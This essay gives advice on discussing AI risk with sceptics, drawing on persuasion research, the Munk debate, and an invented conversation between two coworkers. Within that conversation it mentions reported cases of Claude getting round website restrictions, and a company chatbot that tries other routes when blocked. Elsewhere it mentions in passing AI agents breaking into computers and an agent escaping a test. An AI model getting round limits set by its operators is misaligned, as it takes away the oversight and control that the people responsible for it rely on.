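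A swing measures the net change in votes, so Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to conclude in its notice that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The three-point swing to the sceptics could also have come from 20% of the audience moving to their side and 17% moving the other way. The voting system also broke down, so people voted later by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. Even with 1,000 replies from a random part of the audience, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points. Sceptics can say they won by the rules of the event, but the result doesn't show much about how people respond to the arguments.

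All of this happened before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers, so a listener today starts with different information. Newer message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with jobs, relationships and mental health. That is good advice for a campaign, but a person who has just called talk of extinction nonsense has raised a different subject and may notice if the reply avoids it.

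### Asking and restating

The Munk Debate also shows what happens when nobody asks what the other side means. *Munk AI debate* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, lists five ways the speakers talked past one another. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the risk so that engineers would solve it. In Byrnes's comparison, an outsider who says that fires seldom spread through cities and a fire chief who says that the spread of fire is an extremely serious problem may agree on every fact.

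The speakers also kept moving from whether AI is a threat to when it will arrive, what governments should do and whether other problems matter more. Byrnes, who is on Bengio's side, complains that Bengio came close to conceding that only AI arriving within 20 years would be worth worrying about. One question at the start, such as "do you mean it can't happen, or that we'll prevent it?", would have saved time.

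The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1960 that each side in a dispute should restate the other's position to the other's satisfaction before replying. The best evidence that listening matters comes from door-to-door canvassing. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2020 on experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters. In one experiment, arguments alone did not change attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories, attitudes improved for at least four months.

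The improvement was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, and it was in how people feel about a group. A story about one's own immigrant grandmother is relevant to those feelings, but it is hard to think of a personal story that bears on whether a superintelligence would resist correction. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics and worried people could state each other's best arguments fairly accurately after weeks of discussion, but they barely changed their minds. So restating an objection probably won't persuade anyone, but it is worth doing because it stops people from spending an hour answering an objection nobody made.

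### Finding one point and answering it

Byrnes also guesses which single point might move each sceptic. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build an obedient AI with human-level abilities. If someone convinced him that his design would fail, Byrnes thinks, he would also drop several of his other arguments, such as the claim that good people's AIs will stop bad people's AIs. With Mitchell, Byrnes would begin by arguing that nobody should be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away. Byrnes is an opponent guessing from a distance, but in a private conversation one can ask the sceptic what they would have to see to change their mind.

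The answer then has to suit the listener. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, asked 28 people who had published at leading AI conferences to rate introductory readings on AI safety. Respondents preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. Some disliked the emphasis on fear and asked for experimental evidence. This was a small pilot, and people can like an essay without being persuaded by it. But there is much more experimental evidence to offer now than in 2022.

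Research on people who reject established science offers some guidance on what an answer should contain. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six experiments with a total of 1,773 participants, who read or heard an interview with someone who rejected scientific findings. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. In one version of the interview, nobody replied. In the others, a defender of the science corrected the facts, exposed the speaker's faulty technique of argument, or did both. For example, when the speaker demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe, the defender could cite its safety record or point out that no medicine, not even aspirin, meets that standard.

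The table gives the effects in standard deviations. "Intention" means the intention to act, for example by getting vaccinated.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| A defender replied, compared with nobody replying | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| The defender corrected the facts | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| The defender exposed the technique | +0.31 | +0.31 |
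| The defender did both, compared with only one | +0.14 | +0.09 |

An effect of 0.3 means the average person who heard the reply ended up more favourable than about 62% of those who did not. Correcting the facts and exposing the technique both worked, and neither backfired, even among American conservatives, whom Schmid and Betsch had thought most likely to react badly. The margins of error in the last row include zero, so there is no good evidence that doing both is better than doing one well. That supports answering a single point, although the experiments compared kinds of reply, not how many objections were answered.

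A longer exchange can do more to change someone's mind. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and then GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims to be true. Unlike an essay, the model could answer the reasons each person had given.

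The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI persuaded people best in long conversations full of information. It warns that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and that people may not choose to have such conversations outside an experiment. The warning about accuracy probably applies to human advocates too, because someone who judges a conversation only by how much the other person's view changed has a reason to overstate the evidence.

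### When the experts disagree

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI risk. The psychologists knew which answer was right. Vaccines are safe and astronauts did land on the Moon, so moving people toward the intended answer made their beliefs more accurate. But AI researchers disagree about the risk by factors of a thousand or more. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a persuasive speaker raises a listener's estimate from 0.5% to 10%. The conversation would be a success by the standards of these experiments, but the listener's estimate would be less accurate than before.

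The research should apply fairly well to claims in the dispute that are settled. Baum (2018), in a companion to his paper on scepticism as a political tool, cites Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI. A survey had found 45 such projects, one at Pinker's own university. Pinker had made a factual mistake, so a correction was the right reply. But nobody knows whether a superintelligence would want power, so someone who "corrects" the claim that it would not is pretending to know.

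Baum blurs this distinction when he extends "misinformation" to claims that may later turn out to be false. On that definition, one side of every open question in science is spreading misinformation, though nobody yet knows which side. But he recognises that experts on superintelligence don't agree on much, and thinks the first task is to look for agreement grounded in good analysis.

Exposing a faulty technique is riskier still. Schmid and Betsch's list of techniques includes impossible expectations, fake experts and conspiracy theories. A sceptic who demands proof of extinction before accepting any precaution has an impossible expectation, as does a safety advocate who demands proof that a new model could never do harm. It is fair to point this out by describing the argument. But calling a critic a "fake expert" or a "denier" judges the person, and that judgement is usually wrong when qualified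 people hold the same view.

### Conceding what is right

In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed about a hundred studies of whether persuasive messages should mention opposing arguments. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that left it out, but those that raised it without answering it were slightly less persuasive. So a concession helps when the speaker has a reply, and probably hurts otherwise.

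An honest speaker also has to concede points that may leave the listener less persuaded about AI. Nobody can derive the probability of an AI catastrophe, and many forecasts of superhuman AI have failed. A sceptic who says so is right, and "yes, but" is a poor response unless something useful follows. Conceding these points gives the listener some reason to believe the speaker if they later say that a piece of evidence is strong.

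Concessions may also make people less defensive. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, complain that people hear criticism of AI systems as an accusation that users are bad people. Both are fierce critics of the AI industry and unsympathetic to talk about superintelligence, but safety advocates have the same difficulty. An engineer who has spent ten years on machine learning may hear "this technology could kill everyone" as a criticism of that work.

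Baum suggests pairing warnings about superintelligence with something that affirms the listener's sense of worth, because the idea of a machine that outperforms everybody threatens that sense of worth. The research he relies on is about other subjects. Asking an engineer how they would test a system for a particular failure is a better way to follow his advice than flattery, because the engineer probably does know more about such testing than the person asking.

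### A conversation with a sceptical colleague

Suppose Marta, an engineer at an insurance company, says over lunch that AI safety is science fiction. Her colleague Owen, who has read a lot about it, tells her that instrumental convergence makes power-seeking the default for any sufficiently capable optimiser. Marta asks what that means in plain English. Owen says that Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel Prize and is frightened, so perhaps she should be too. She says that other experts aren't. Owen replies that she'd see it if her bonus didn't depend on the claims bot, and Marta picks up her tray and leaves.

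Readers made similar complaints after Alexander's experiment, when they discussed one of the essays in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Several wondered how anyone outside the field could follow a dense sentence about "von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics". One reader distrusted the essay's list of important people who were worried, because an outsider can't tell whether the writer has picked only those who agree. The same reader gave up when the essay wrongly described what she was thinking. Its author, Lyle Cantor, took this well and said he should probably stop guessing at readers' thoughts.

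Owen could have begun by asking Marta what she meant by AI safety. She would have said she meant the stuff about robots killing everyone. She considers testing the claims bot just engineering and has no quarrel with it. He could then have asked what she wanted people to stop doing, and she would have said she wanted the company to stop inviting speakers who talk about extinction.

"So you think it can't happen," Owen says.

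"No, I think nobody can test it. Anyone can make up a story."

He tries again to state her objection, saying that people tell stories about extinction but have nothing to test. She agrees that this is her view. He asks what would make it seem less like a story. After a moment she says that a real system would have to get around a limit without anyone telling it to.

Owen tells her about the cases Anthropic published in October, in which Claude got round restrictions on real websites. He adds that the incidents did little damage and don't suggest a long-term plan. Marta says it sounds like sloppy permissions.

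"Some of it, yes," he says. "I'd still like to know how often ours tries."

She would like to know that too. They decide to record every time the claims bot is blocked and tries another way through, and to review the results in a month. Marta still thinks extinction is a silly subject for a company talk. Owen says one of the speakers was in fact pretty bad, and they go back to work.

He used one piece of evidence, the kind she had asked for, and told her its limits before she had to find them. His first attempt to restate her view was wrong, and if he had argued from it, he would have spent lunch defending the possibility of superintelligence to someone who hadn't denied it. Marta is an invented and cooperative colleague, and a real one might have said that Anthropic made the cases up.

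### Speaking to the audience, or not answering

In a public argument, your opponent is often the person least likely to change their mind. Pinker turned down a public debate with Alexander because he regards such events as a spectator sport, and the Munk Debate is some evidence for his view. Byrnes thinks both sides there chose arguments partly for the mood they would create, which he says is a good way to win a debate but doesn't help find the truth.

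The listeners are the people worth addressing. Baum suggests that engaging undecided people may be more productive than engaging those already spreading a false claim. In an online thread, this means writing one clear reply for a stranger who might read it later and ignoring the provocations that follow. Schmid and Betsch measured how rebuttals affect such listeners, and found that the listeners did worst when nobody replied. Still, Singal, writing for the British Psychological Society, advises people to keep their expectations modest, and Schmid and Betsch call public rebuttal "only one building block" in the effort against misinformation.

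Silence can be better when a reply would spread the claim. Suppose that a false claim has reached A people who will also see the reply, and that the reply would bring it to B people who would otherwise never have met it. If the reply does each of the first group an amount of good g, and leaves each newcomer worse off by h, then it is worth making when

A × g > B × h

Suppose g is five times h. A foolish post with 200 readers isn't worth answering for someone with 20,000 followers, because the reply would reach 100 newcomers for every person it helped. A false statement on national television is usually worth answering, because nearly everyone who sees the reply will already have heard the statement. Nobody has measured g and h for claims about AI, so the ratio of five is only an illustration.

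Baum also warns that a professional contrarian may enjoy criticism and profit from it. He cites the climate campaigner George Marshall, who warned climate scientists against debating professional deniers because the deniers tended to be better debaters, especially on television. Baum would prefer journalists to stage debates on open questions, such as how far governments should regulate AI.

Baum is less convincing when he recommends damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation. His evidence includes an experiment in which researchers warned randomly chosen American state legislators by letter that fact-checkers might expose false statements. The legislators who received the letters made fewer false statements. But the letters concerned statements that a fact-checker could check, and the slogan Baum suggests, "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", contains nothing to check.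 A listener who admires Pinker would learn only that safety advocates dislike him. Baum acknowledges that such attacks can spoil relationships and harm the critic's own reputation.

When a reply is worthwhile, a bare denial may not be enough. Baum describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story, perhaps because nothing else explained the fire. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, a summary of his paper, therefore recommends explaining in detail what is true and why the false version is wrong. It also suggests warning people about misleading claims before they hear them. So the reply "AI companies did not invent these fears to sell products" works better if it also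 mentions Wiener's warning in 1960.

### Backing the same measures without sharing a risk estimate

Two people can finish a conversation with very different estimates of the risk and still want the same thing done. A measure is worthwhile if

b + p × r × L > c

where b is the good it does even if no catastrophe was ever coming. The rest is the familiar test. When b alone is greater than c, the value of p no longer matters.

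The incident-reporting scheme discussed earlier means giving up as much good as saving 100 lives, and it removes 1% of the risk of extinction. If it also prevents enough ordinary accidents to save 120 lives, even someone who thinks that risk is zero should support it. If it prevents only enough to save 60, the lower risk of extinction has to make up the other 40, which it does if the probability of extinction is at least one in two million.

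The research group that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced in November 2026 is a good place to look for such measures, because its founders are hard to place on either side. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected part of that set, and say it must become central.

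They don't make this argument, but it follows fairly easily that people can support resilience whatever their estimate of the risk. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is better protected against a criminal with a chatbot, an AI agent that has escaped from a test, and a failed software update. A person who believes in only one of these dangers still has a reason to pay for the backup. The same goes for fixing flaws in widely used software before an attacker finds them.

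Opponents can also both support measurement. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning if AI starts to speed up its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. A sceptic may expect more rejections and a worried person may expect the agents to improve, but they can agree in advance on what they would learn from either result. That also gives them an answer to "What would change your mind?" that doesn't depend on anyone being honest about their feelings.

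Such agreement is common among the public. In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. People could hold this view without believing in an AI takeover. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so some may have been thinking mainly about the latter.

The method stops working when b is small. A long halt to advanced AI development would do little good if there were no danger of catastrophe, so people who disagree about p will keep disagreeing about the halt. Kapoor and colleagues criticise those who rely mainly on slowing AI down, and talking about hospitals will not persuade them to support a pause. People who worry about the same danger can also disagree about measures. Byrnes puts the chance of extinction within 50 years at more than 10%, yet in 2023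 he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs.

Someone who wants both backup systems and a pause should say so. A sceptic who supports backup systems and later learns that they were meant as a step toward a pause has good reason to feel tricked.

### When to stop

Research offers almost no guidance on when to end such a conversation, but continuing takes time that an advocate could use to talk to other people. The median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues spent 80 hours on it and hardly changed their view. In the same time, an advocate could have 160 half-hour conversations with people who had hardly thought about the subject. Nobody has shown that those would achieve more, but the 80th hour with one person would probably achieve less than the first half-hour with another.

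The clearest sign that it's time to stop is that no evidence would change the other person's mind. They may say so outright, or they may name a test and then replace it when somebody meets it. One replacement may be an honest attempt to say what they meant in the first place. After the second, it is reasonable to say, "I don't think I can give you anything that would matter to you," and talk about something else. Safety advocates should be able to name evidence that would lower their own estimate of the risk before they complain that a sceptic can't name any that would raise theirs.

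The conversation should also end once the disagreement has become precise. Two people may discover that one of them trusts long chains of reasoning about machines that don't exist yet and the other doesn't. They won't settle that in one conversation, but they can state the difference, agree on any measure that doesn't depend on it, and perhaps choose something to check in a year.

Sometimes the objector has the better argument. If someone rejects a bill because it would burden small firms without protecting anyone, and the advocate has no answer, the honest course is to admit that and reread the bill. A person who is tired, busy or bored by the subject doesn't owe anyone a discussion. They may come back to it later, and that will probably be easier if the last conversation ended before they wanted it to.
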